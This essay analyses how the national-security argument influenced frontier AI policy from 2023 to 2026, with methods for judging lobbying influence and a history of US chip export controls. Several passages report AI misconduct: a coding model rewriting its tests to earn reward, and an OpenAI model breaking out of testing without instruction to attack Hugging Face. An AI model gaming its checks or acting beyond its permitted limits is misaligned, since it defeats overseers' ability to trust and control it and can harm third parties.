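# What the National Security Argument Achieved for Frontier AI Safety Policy, 2023–2026

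## Who made the security argument, and what they wanted from it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models, and since 2023 governments have been trying to decide whether to test them, restrict them or leave them alone. Some of the people pressing for tests and restrictions are safety advocates, meaning researchers, think tanks, funders and company staff who mainly want to make a catastrophe from advanced AI less likely. Many of them, especially in Washington, made the security argument, which presents the case for tests and restrictions as a matter of national security. They talked about biological weapons, hacking, theft and China more than about machines escaping human control.

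Political scientists call it securitisation when such a case succeeds. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines this as recasting an issue as a threat to survival, urgent enough to justify exceptional measures and fewer decision-makers. Success means only that the portrayal was persuasive, as *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* points out, and is little evidence of whether the threat is real.

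### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Safety advocates worry about several things, and the security argument covers some of them much better than others.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for attacks. RUSI, citing Anthropic, reports that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercial model to automate most of a hacking operation against about thirty targets. Misalignment means that the AI system itself pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. For example, if a company trains a coding model by rewarding it whenever a program passes its tests, the model may learn to rewrite the tests, which is misalignment even though nobody is using the model for an attack.

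Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The nearest public example is from July 2026, when an internal OpenAI model broke out of testing, without instruction, and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The policy writer Anton Leicht recounts the episode in *Locked Down*. The model acted well outside the limits its engineers had set, but the episode does not meet the full definition because people could still stop the model.

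The original safety agenda covered both risks, which Leicht's *The New AI Policy Frontier* summarises as AI's "propensity to escape human control and its susceptibility to criminal misuse". Security officials immediately recognise criminal misuse because it has a culprit, but a model that escapes control with no culprit behind it is a much stranger problem to bring to a defence committee.

### Three versions of the argument

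People who make the security argument usually run several claims together. It helps to pull them apart, because each one supports different policies.

In the attacker version of the argument, AI lets more people do terrible things. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this argument in full to the Senate in July 2023. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether language models could supply the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon. Models at the time could supply some of these steps, but unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that, if the trend continued, models would be able to supply all of them within two or three years. Senators from both parties were alarmed, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

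This version supports testing models for dangerous knowledge before release, training them to refuse dangerous requests, and spending more on biodefence. It also supports limits on publishing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model and remove its safeguards. It gives much less support to research on misalignment, or to rules about how a company uses a model internally, because the harm it describes starts with a malicious customer. A government that already has a testing programme can partly make up for this by adding tests. Amodei did ask for some that would measure whether a system could escape control, but he ranked them below tests for biology, hacking and radiological materials, which were to have "top priority".

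In the theft version of the security argument, AI is an asset that rivals may steal. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with deep ties to the Pentagon, made this argument to senators in April 2023. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) feared "new cyber weapons and bioweapons for which we don't have reliable defenses", which would most likely be built with models stolen from the United States or with American technology. This argument readily supports strict cybersecurity at AI companies and tracking where advanced chips go.

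The theft version of the argument can't support any measure concerned with how a well-guarded model behaves. Protecting a misaligned model from theft doesn't make it aligned. Secrecy can even make its faults harder to find, since outsiders find many of them. Leicht warns in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that a government can dismiss outside experts by saying they have no insight into the real, secret capabilities.

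In the China version of the security argument, AI is a contest that the United States must not lose. The natural policy is export controls, which require a government licence to send goods, software or knowledge to certain countries or people. Amodei tied this to safety by arguing that a secure lead gives America "enough breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies". The country can later give up some of its lead to be more cautious. Many advocates have since relied on the same argument.

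That link is clever, but it is the weakest part of the argument, because somebody has to decide to use the savings and the idea of a contest doesn't oblige them to. People who accept the same premise have drawn opposite conclusions. Roll Call's *Winning the AI arms race holds appeal for both parties* (2026) reports that in early 2026 a Republican subcommittee chairman cited the race as a reason to build energy supplies for data centres, while the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee cited it to attack the sale of AI chips to China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, held that America wins when the world runs on American technology, which is a reason to sell more chips. The China version of the argument doesn't support a treaty with Beijing, or slowing American developers down for its own sake.

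### Who made the case

Matheny had worked on both AI safety and national security before RAND, researching existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, running the US intelligence community's advanced research agency, and working on technology and security in the Biden White House. *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), given to a Senate committee in March 2023, recommended eight actions. Several are ordinary security measures, such as collecting more intelligence on foreign AI companies. Others come from the safety agenda: a regulatory framework for AI, tracking of high-performance chips and what people use them for, and a rule that AI systems the government buys must not misbehave "due to accidents or adversaries", where "accidents" covers misalignment.

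Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks and backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion on a technology policy training programme and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* explains that the foundation had been impressed by Matheny's record on technology and security. The foundation later gave $6 million to RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, a grant that Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* lists under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". A funder worried about catastrophe therefore knowingly funded work at a security institution, though this isn't evidence that anyone at RAND was insincere.

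The same foundation supported the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, and the Horizon fellowships, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. CSET did some of the analysis behind the chip controls. Its interim director, Helen Toner, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that the strategy had since become muddled. Among officials, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* picks out Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who moved from CSET's circle into technology posts in the Biden White House. (Transformer, an AI news site, has the same main funder as these groups, so its doubts about the race story are not an enemy's.)

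Amodei was the most prominent voice from the companies. In his July 2023 testimony, he asked for a secure supply chain, from chip-making machines to finished models; a testing and auditing regime that models must pass before release; and money for research on measuring what models can do. By summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had a head of national security policy. Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* introduces both of them.

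Safety advocates' most important listener in Britain was Prime Minister Rishi Sunak. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Leicht credits his repeated meetings with leading advocates for the founding of the UK's AI Safety Institute and for the international summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023.

### Tactic, belief and plain rivalry

Some of the people who made the security argument said openly that they chose it because it worked. *Aligning AI safety projects with a Republican administration*, a post written as the Biden presidency was ending, advised that the handover would call for changes in "strategy and framing" and predicted that security interests would dominate any regulation of AI over the next four years. In *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference*, a safety advocate who had addressed American nationalists reported having "tried to meet them where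 they are" and having learned which arguments work on conservatives.

There was a reason to choose China as the theme. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done", Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer.

Amodei most likely believed in the security dangers and also found them useful, so a simple split between tacticians and believers fits poorly. In testimony, Amodei called long-term risks, including threats to humanity as a whole, potentially real, but said they were hard for policymakers to approach because they were abstract and distant. It may be best, Amodei said, to address them "indirectly", through nearer dangers that serve as practice. That is a tactical reason, stated in public. But the biological research was real work, and Amodei also told the senators that rigorous safety standards might bring a "substantial slowdown in AI development" and that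 this might be necessary, which someone merely tailoring a pitch to a committee worried about China would have left out.

For others the evidence conflicts. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, reads the early writings of Amodei and of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as showing a deep conviction that AI is a winner-take-all game. Yet Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, and one official came to regard this as a sales pitch. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system at least as good as people at essentially all mental work.)

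Some China hawks made the security argument without giving AI safety as a reason. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* reports that in November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI its top recommendation. Asked about it, commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that America needed to be "the first mover" and could do so through contracts with AI companies. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI.

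Security hawks and safety advocates could still want the same policies, and sometimes they wrote together. Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* notes that hawks and effective altruists, members of the charitable movement from which many safety advocates come, both tend to favour export controls. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI sells to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. Two months later Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Dan Hendrycks, a leading safety advocate and the only one of the three known chiefly for wanting AI made safe. The paper warns that AI could help rogue actors cause catastrophe and could upset the balance of power between states (Hendrycks,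 Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It proposes that the great powers deter one another from destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

### Leicht on why the pitch wore out

The best-developed account of the tactic comes from Leicht, who is sympathetic to safety policy but thinks its advocates have often used poor tactics. In 2023, Leicht writes, they were working on "a blank piece of paper". Politicians knew they understood little about AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. Advocates included their own conclusions in the explanation and fitted the case to the listener, talking to conservatives about national security and to liberals about reining in big tech.

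Leicht thought this had stopped working by February 2025. Politicians knew more about AI by then, and believed they knew even more than they did, so briefing them no longer gave advocates much influence. The experts were also no longer neutral. They had publicly taken sides on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to safety-test powerful models, and Republicans had come to see AI safety as part of Biden-era tech regulation. The underlying problem was that advocates had little leverage. Voters tell pollsters they like safety rules but consider them a low priority, neither party had adopted the cause, and the measures cost too much to pass Congress unnoticed.

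Leicht argued that renaming "safety" as "security" would not fix any of this, because officials would recognise the same people making the same demands. Advocates would have to give something up. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (May 2025), Leicht added that a sudden enthusiasm for beating China made advocates look like opportunists to Republicans and turncoats to Democrats. It had also given the other side language to use against them. The administration had just scrapped Biden's framework for limiting AI chip exports, and it defended the move with the same talk of winning the race that it had been hearing from AI policy groups for months.

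This is a commentator's judgement, without interviews or voting records behind it, but events in early 2025 fit it. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, as Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recalls. A month later the US standards agency told its partner scientists to drop "AI safety" from the skills it expected of members, according to German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*

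The account fits 2026 less well. In March 2025 Leicht had argued that a security takeover of AI was far from inevitable. By summer 2026 Leicht thought it would happen, and that the case for it was too strong on the merits to oppose directly. But Leicht attributes the change to alarming models and frightened officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, came to the subject through small banks' worries about hacking. If that's right, security concerns returned strongly, but the advocates' wording may have had little to do with it.

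### Turning points, 2023 to November 2026

- March 2023: Matheny tells a Senate committee that AI poses grave security challenges, including new cyber and biological weapons.
- July 2023: Amodei warns senators that AI could help unskilled people make biological weapons.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- November 2024: The US-China commission urges Congress to fund a race to AGI.
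- January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's executive order on AI on the first day of the new term.
- February 2025: Vance disowns AI safety in Paris, and Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- May 2025: The Trump administration scraps Biden's framework for limiting AI chip exports.
- June 2025: The Commerce Department renames its own AI Safety Institute CAISI, which becomes CAISSI in autumn 2026.
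- 2 June 2026: A White House order sets up a voluntary government preview of the most capable models before release.
- 12 June 2026: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.
- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI over that attack, the Los Angeles Times reports.

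## How to tell whether an argument caused a policy

Since 2023 governments have adopted several policies that safety advocates had asked for, sometimes in nearly the advocates' own words, but this doesn't show that the security argument contributed much. A government may restrict chip sales to China because of trade or military rivalry, and a think tank that spent two years recommending the restriction will look influential whether or not its advice had any effect. Leicht's account of 2026, in which officials responded to alarming models and the advocates' wording may have had little effect, is also a claim about causes and needs the same checking as an advocate's claim of influence.

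A reasonable check has six steps:

1. State the policy exactly: which body did what, to whom, and when. "The government got serious about AI security" is too vague to have a cause.
2. Find out whether officials were already planning it before anyone made the argument to them.
3. Look for traces of the advocates, such as matching numbers and definitions in drafts, or former colleagues in the office that wrote the text.
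4. List the rival causes. For AI these are mostly trade policy, the commercial interests of industry, a shock such as a hack or a startling new model, and a change of president.
5. See whether the policy lasted.
6. See whether it made a catastrophe less likely.

An argument can be fully responsible for a rule that did no good, or for one that the next president revoked within a week. Whether a policy lasted and whether it reduced risk are therefore separate questions from what caused it.

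Stating the policy exactly fixes what would count as success. People who choose that standard after seeing the result can judge the same group influential or not. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes a case study of an oil companies' forum that wanted to stop a European compensation fund for oil spills. The forum stopped the fund and, as it had hoped, got decisions moved to the international level. The case study still concluded that the forum wasn't particularly influential, because its influence only touched technical questions. Dür replies that a group that gets what it wanted should count as highly influential.

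### Hoop tests and smoking guns

In process tracing, political scientists go through the evidence from a single case step by step to see which explanation holds up. For a lobbying campaign, they look at what the group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded and what the final text contained.

Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, judges how much a clue is worth by whether the prediction it tests is certain and unique. A prediction is certain if the clue must appear whenever the explanation is true, and unique if nothing else would plausibly produce the clue.

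A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if a hypothesis is true but could also exist if it is false. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. If not, the accused is innocent, but being in the state proves very little. For a policy, the obvious hoop test is timing. If officials had settled on a rule before advocates made their argument, the argument didn't cause the decision, although it may have helped win support for the rule later.

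A smoking-gun test uses a prediction that is unique but not certain. Finding a suspect standing over the body with a smoking gun is strong evidence of guilt, but a suspect without one may still be guilty. The policy equivalent would be an internal memo in which an official explains that the draft changed because of a particular think tank's paper. Officials rarely write such memos, so not finding one is only weak evidence that the paper had no influence.

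Van Evera describes two more kinds of test. Doubly decisive tests, like film from a bank's security camera, can confirm or refute an explanation, but they are rare. Van Evera concedes that researchers usually have straws in the wind, which are inconclusive by themselves. Examples include a meeting between an advocate and a minister, or a speech that borrows an advocate's phrase.

It's easy to mistake suggestive evidence (a "straw in the wind") for near-conclusive evidence (a "smoking gun"). Van Evera mentions a secret meeting in December 1912 between the German Kaiser and the country's military leaders, which some historians took as proof that Germany's elite was plotting a major war. Critics answered that the Kaiser often vented by saying things he didn't mean. Because that explanation was also plausible, the meeting was weaker evidence than it seemed. Similarly, a senator who quotes a safety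 think tank at a hearing may only have wanted a good line for a position they already held.

A third factor can also produce both the argument and the policy. Van Evera points out that sales of mittens and snow blowers rise and fall together in the northern United States because winter drives both. Similarly, a frightening new AI model could prompt advocates to make the argument and officials to act, so the two would be correlated even if no official read anything the advocates wrote.

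According to Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011), passing a hoop test weakens rival explanations only somewhat, while passing a smoking-gun test weakens them substantially. Collier's original scheme treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive, like suspects in a murder committed by one person. A 2019 addendum corrects this, crediting Sherry Zaks with showing that they can also be compatible. Rival explanations for a policy usually are compatible. For example, a trade hawk, a chip company and a safety think tank can all push for the same rule, and the rule may have needed support from any two of them.

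### Adding up weak evidence

Since most clues are straws, it helps to have a way of adding them up. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, uses Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. It takes three numbers: how likely the explanation seemed beforehand (the prior), how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true, and how likely the same evidence would be if it were false. Then:

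updated probability = (prior × chance of the evidence if true) ÷ [(prior × chance if true) + ((1 − prior) × chance if false)]

In Bennett's illustration, an explanation starts with a probability of 0.40. The chance of finding a smoking gun is 0.20 if the explanation is true and 0.05 if it is false. Finding one raises the explanation's probability to 0.73, while looking and not finding one lowers it only to 0.36. The strength of the find depends on the ratio between the two chances, here four to one.

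Now an invented example about AI. Suppose a government orders cloud companies to report any customer who rents more than 5,000 advanced chips. A year earlier, a safety think tank had proposed a reporting rule on security grounds, with the same threshold of 5,000. (The rule and the think tank are both made up, as are all the numbers that follow.)

The prior probability that the think tank's advocacy mattered is set at 0.30. The first piece of evidence is the matching threshold of 5,000. If the advocacy mattered, the chance of a match might be 0.6, since officials who take up a proposal often keep its number but sometimes change it. If it didn't matter, the chance might be 0.15, since officials sometimes pick a round number for a rule they have already decided on. The updated probability is (0.30 × 0.6) / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.15) = 0.18 / 0.285, or about 0.63, so the think tank now seems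 more likely than not to have made a difference.

Suppose someone then finds an older draft in the ministry's files, written before the think tank's proposal, that already contains the figure of 5,000. Suppose also that the chance of finding such a draft is 0.1 if the advocacy mattered and 0.4 if it didn't. Applying the formula again to 0.63 gives 0.30, the starting probability. The two pieces of evidence cancel because the matching threshold was four times as likely if the advocacy mattered, and the old draft was four times as likely if it didn't.

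The think tank may still have influenced the policy by reviving a draft that the ministry had shelved. It may even have got the number from the ministry.

Both clues concern the same number, so the 0.1 and 0.4 in the second calculation must be the chances of finding the old draft given that the thresholds match. Bennett warns that a piece of evidence wholly determined by another adds nothing. For example, five news articles that all rely on one think tank's press release count as a single clue.

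The formula also helps catch overconfidence. Bennett calculates that moving from 40 percent to 95 percent confidence in an explanation requires evidence about 28 times as likely if the explanation is true as if it's false. Hardly anything in the public record on AI policy is that strong.

Bennett reports some methodologists' objection that such numbers give a false sense of precision, and the reply that researchers make these assumptions anyway and might as well show them. Both points seem right. As of 2014 Bennett knew of no full study that had traced a process with explicit priors and numerical updating, which suggests that researchers found the numbers hard to supply. For real AI policies, the arithmetic is mainly useful as a reminder to estimate how likely a piece of evidence would be if the advocates had not campaigned, before relying on it.

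### Would the policy have passed anyway?

A confident finding that advocacy "mattered" does not show that a policy depended on it. For example, a think tank might have improved a definition in a rule that would have been adopted anyway. To tell whether adoption depended on the argument, one has to compare the chance of adoption with the argument to the chance without it.

Say that the invented chip-rental rule had a 0.8 chance of adoption with the argument and a 0.6 chance without it. Picture 100 versions of the same year. With the think tank making its case, the government adopts the rule in 80 of them. With the think tank silent, it adopts the rule in 60. If those 60 are all among the 80, then the other 20 needed the argument. So once the rule has passed, the probability that it needed the argument is:

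(0.8 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8 = 0.25

The argument raised the chance of the rule passing by 20 percentage points, but the rule was likely to pass anyway. If it passed, there would be a three in four chance that the think tank was celebrating something that would have happened without its argument.

The calculation assumes that the argument never backfires by blocking a rule that would otherwise have passed. That assumption isn't safe, since Leicht describes how advocates' talk of beating China gave their opponents useful language. Suppose the argument alienates a key official, and so blocks the rule, in 10 of the 60 years in which it would have passed anyway. Then only 50 of the 80 successes would have happened without the argument, and the other 30 needed it, which makes the probability 0.375. It could be as high as 0.5. So 0.25 is a minimum, and the probability exceeds it only if the argument also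 blocks some rules that would otherwise have passed.

The 0.8 and the 0.6 must also apply to the same circumstances. Advocates tend to back proposals that are already more likely to pass, so comparing the success rates of proposals they backed with those they ignored would overstate their influence.

### What lobbying research leads one to expect

The prior of 0.30 in the example was arbitrary. For real policies, a better starting point is research on how often lobbying works, which is not very often.

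The most useful study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). It covers a random sample of 98 federal issues, from trade with China to how much Medicaid pays clinical social workers. Earlier political scientists had tended to study famous fights, which are unrepresentative. To build the sample, Baumgartner and colleagues drew lobbying organisations from official disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one which federal issue they had worked on most recently. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

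Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy changed on 41 percent of the issues they studied. Resources explained less than 5 percent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, while wanting to keep the existing policy was one of the best predictors of success. This puts safety advocates, who mostly want new rules, at a disadvantage and helps anyone defending an existing rule.

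Baumgartner and colleagues' finding on framing bears directly on the security argument. They judged that a new way of presenting the issue had taken hold in only four of the 98 cases, though many people in Washington believe that the right words can transform an issue. In three of those four, the new framing joined the existing arguments without replacing them. The only complete change was in the debate over an old tax on telephone bills. Phone companies were trying to abolish the tax when the economy turned down, and the government's need for revenue came to dominate the debate. The weak economy caused that shift, which worked against the lobbyists.

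The study covers only *re*framing. If it also covered how issues are first framed, its results would nearly refute the idea that the security argument achieved much. Baumgartner and colleagues stress that they couldn't observe initial framing, because the lobbyists mostly named issues that had already been debated for some time. Frontier AI was new to most politicians in 2023, so whoever explained it to them had a real chance to shape how they saw it, and nothing in the 98 cases rules that out. By 2025 both parties had views on AI, so the discouraging figures apply more strongly from then on.

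The study also gives an example of a shock causing policy changes that advocates might like to claim credit for. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, lobbyists rushed to present their requests as matters of national security. The trade group for road sign manufacturers asked for more federal money on the grounds that better street signs would prevent traffic jams after a terrorist attack. Some lobbies managed to attach a proposal they had already been working on to the new security laws. In such cases the attacks created the opportunity, and the security wording helped those who had a proposal ready. An advocate who has a draft ready when a shock comes deserves some credit, but less than one who persuaded officials without a shock.

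About 40 percent of the advocates in the study were government officials, which makes it harder to separate the people making an argument from the people hearing it. AI policy has plenty of similar cases, because several people from safety-minded institutions took government jobs. Dür lists influence over who decides as a separate channel, alongside lobbying officials, campaigning in public and the power that businesses have because governments need their investment. If a think tank's former researcher drafts a rule inside the government, nobody may need to lobby for it, and a search for lobbying would then find nothing.

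Dür compares three ways of measuring a group's influence. Process tracing tends to understate it, because the record is nearly always missing some link in the causal chain. Comparing outcomes with what the group wanted tends to overstate it, because groups sometimes get what they want for reasons unrelated to their efforts. Surveys that ask who has influence measure reputation. Dür recommends combining methods. For AI policy, a sensible way to do this is to treat the match between a policy and what advocates wanted as an upper limit on their influence, and the documented chain of events as a lower limit.

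### What a security label should bring with it

Securitisation, the recasting of an issue as a threat to survival, gives another kind of clue. The theory comes from Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde's 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that the issue can be environmental, economic, societal or political as well as military.

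In securitisation theory, calling something a security issue is itself an act, much as making a promise is. E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* describes it as an attempt to convince an audience to lift an issue above politics. The attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts that survival is at stake and that ordinary procedure is too slow.

If officials accept the security argument and think survival is at stake, we should expect them to act quickly, keep some of what they know secret, and shift power to the executive, because a president can sign an order while Congress can spend two years amending a bill. A policy with these features fits the idea that the security argument succeeded, and a slow statute with extensive public consultation fits it less well. This is only weak evidence, since American presidents sign orders on all sorts of subjects and companies can get secrecy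 for commercial reasons.

The same features affect whether a policy lasts and whether it helps. Speed is valuable if the danger is close. But if a president orders a policy alone, the next president can cancel it without anyone else's approval, and secrecy makes it harder for outside researchers to notice that a policy isn't working.

*Securitisation Theory* also suggests asking whose security is at stake, from what, and who is to provide it. Advocates and officials can both use the word "security" but answer these questions differently. A safety advocate may want to protect everyone from an AI system nobody can control, while an official may hear a request to protect the United States from China. The official can then fully accept the security argument and adopt a policy the advocate never wanted.

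### How these judgements go wrong

The people who know most about a policy often have a reason to misdescribe how it came about. Dür notes that associations may exaggerate their influence to impress their members. AI policy groups mostly answer to funders rather than members, and a think tank that needs its grant renewed has a reason to claim credit for a new rule. Officials, however, usually deny that anyone influenced them, and some groups play down their influence because a reputation for power can provoke others to organise against them.

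Opponents may exaggerate a group's power to create a public backlash, as Dür points out. He describes charities and businesses in European trade policy each complaining that the other side has all the influence. Similarly, someone who wants to get rid of an AI rule would much rather attribute it to a billionaire's network than say the Commerce Department had wanted it for years. Because opponents and advocates both gain from saying the advocates were powerful, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

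Classified records cause a different problem, because much of what persuades a security official happens in briefings that outsiders can't see. Dür warns against treating missing proof of influence as proof that there was none. But secrecy doesn't justify believing a claim without evidence either. Van Evera discusses historians who blame the Spanish-American War of 1898 on a conspiracy of American leaders who wanted an empire. Sceptics note that no diary, letter or archive mentions one, and believers answer that good conspirators don't leave records. They disagree about how likely a record would be if the conspiracy had existed. If an AI policy rests on a secret briefing, a public trace may be unlikely, so its absence is only weak evidence against influence. If an argument shaped a rule that went through public consultation, it ought to have left plenty of traces, so their absence is stronger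 evidence against influence.

Looking only at policies that passed makes any argument seem stronger than it is. Baumgartner and colleagues quote the political scientist James Druckman's remark that "nearly every time scholars look for a framing effect, they tend to find it". This happens when people choose cases because they are interesting. A fair count must include the proposals that advocates made on security grounds and that failed, as well as cases in which nothing changed because advocates successfully defended a rule. Dür points out that some groups look like failures because an opposing lobby worked against them, even though the result would have been worse without them.

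It's also possible to count policy changes too early. The Progressive Policy Institute, commenting on Baumgartner and colleagues' study, notes that policy had changed on significantly more issues after four years than after two. Much of the AI agenda is less than four years old, so some proposals that appear to have failed as of December 2026 may still be adopted.

### Credit, durability and effect on risk

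Three ratings are enough to judge what the security argument achieved with a given policy.

| Rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | The policy would very probably have passed anyway: less than about a 20% chance that it needed the argument | The argument helped, but the policy had other strong causes: about 20% to 50% | The policy probably would not exist without the argument: above 50% |
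| Durability | No longer in force in December 2026, or a dead letter | In force, but weaker or narrower than at the start, or with little enforcement | In force and working |
| Effect on risk | Little or no difference to the chance of a catastrophe | At least one route to catastrophe is somewhat harder | A major route to catastrophe is much harder |

Credit means how much more likely a policy became because people made the security argument. The invented chip-rental rule, at 0.25, would just qualify as a medium. The percentages help keep ratings like "medium" consistent, but nobody can measure a real case that precisely. If the argument changed only one clause of a policy, it gets credit only for that clause.

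Durability is the easiest to judge, except for the newest measures, which are too recent to rate with confidence. A rule from 2022 that has survived a change of president has been tested much more severely than one from autumn 2026.

A policy's effect on risk is the hardest to rate, because nobody can observe a catastrophe that didn't happen. The evidence has to come from intermediate steps, such as a company fixing a model after a government test or a smuggler failing to get chips. Each danger needs its own rating, because a measure that keeps terrorists away from a model may do nothing about misalignment. Some policies may have made a catastrophe more likely, for instance by speeding up a race, and their effect on risk should be rated negative however much credit the argument deserves for them.

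## Chip export controls before 2023, and who deserves credit for them

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, began requiring a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips and much of the machinery for making them. Some accounts credit or blame safety advocates for the controls. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a fierce critique of the policy, argues that former officials of CSET, the Georgetown think tank, drove it from inside the White House and the Commerce Department. Transformer relays a WIRED report that makes much the same claim about Jason Matheny, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan.

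They supposedly brought with them the idea of compute governance, which means steering AI development by restricting the computing hardware ("compute") it needs. The Cairo Review traces the idea to people working on AI alignment, particularly to early papers by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin, Jack Clark and others. Its appeal is that hardware is hard to copy, whereas anyone can download AI software, much of which companies give away. *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn, 2020), a CSET paper, reports that the most advanced machines for printing chips come from a single firm, which makes a few dozen a year and charges $116 million for each.

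### From ZTE to the October rule

The US government restricted China's access to computing hardware well before CSET existed. In February 2015 BIS put China's National University of Defense Technology and three supercomputing centres on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that can receive American goods only under licence. BIS believed their supercomputers were being used for nuclear weapons work.

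In April 2018 the Trump administration cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American technology, chips included, and nearly bankrupted it before the president relented. The administration added Huawei, a much larger company, to the Entity List in May 2019. In 2020 BIS extended the Huawei restrictions to chips that foreign factories made with American technology, which ended Huawei's supply from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. ITIF's *Export Controls Chip Away US AI Leadership* (2025) notes that TSMC had made Huawei's own AI chip, the Ascend 910, in 2019.

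The Trump administration had also been pressing the Netherlands since 2018 to keep extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips, out of China. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of these machines. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (April 2020) welcomed the Dutch government's recent decision not to renew ASML's licence to ship the machines to China. BIS added SMIC, China's top chipmaker, to its Entity List that December. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and where Matheny also worked, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

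CSET received its founding grant in January 2019 and published its first brief on chips that December, so its chip research can't have caused the action against ZTE or the May 2019 listing of Huawei, or started the pressure on the Dutch. The research could have influenced the 2020 extension of the Huawei restrictions. By the end of 2020, the government had used most of the methods in the 2022 rule, though mainly against named organisations.

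In 2022 the United States widened the target of its chip export controls to a whole country. Nordin (2023) contrasts the Trump administration's erratic treatment of individual companies with the Biden administration's move against the entire semiconductor supply chain. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, explained the reasoning three weeks before the rule, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had used a "sliding scale", trying to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals, but that this was no longer enough for advanced chips and "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible".

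### What the rule restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. BIS measured arithmetic performance by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and set the threshold at 4,800. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores exactly 4,800, as does one that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes per second, inbound and outbound combined.

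Connection speed matters because companies train frontier models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave them idle. But under this test a chip needed a licence only if it reached both thresholds, so a manufacturer could make a very fast chip with slightly slower links and keep selling it. Buchanan later said that the White House should have started with the measure based on performance density that the government adopted in 2023.

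BIS would deny most licence applications by default. The rule also covered chips made in foreign factories with American technology, which was essential because TSMC makes many American-designed chips in Taiwan. A separate clause restricted parts for any Chinese supercomputer capable of 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic within 41,600 cubic feet.

The rest of the rule dealt with China's ability to make chips for itself. Exporters needed a licence to send anything under US jurisdiction to a Chinese factory if they knew it was for making any of these:

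- logic chips, which do calculations, at the 16 or 14 nanometre generation or smaller, or with non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors;
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less;
- flash storage chips with 128 or more layers.

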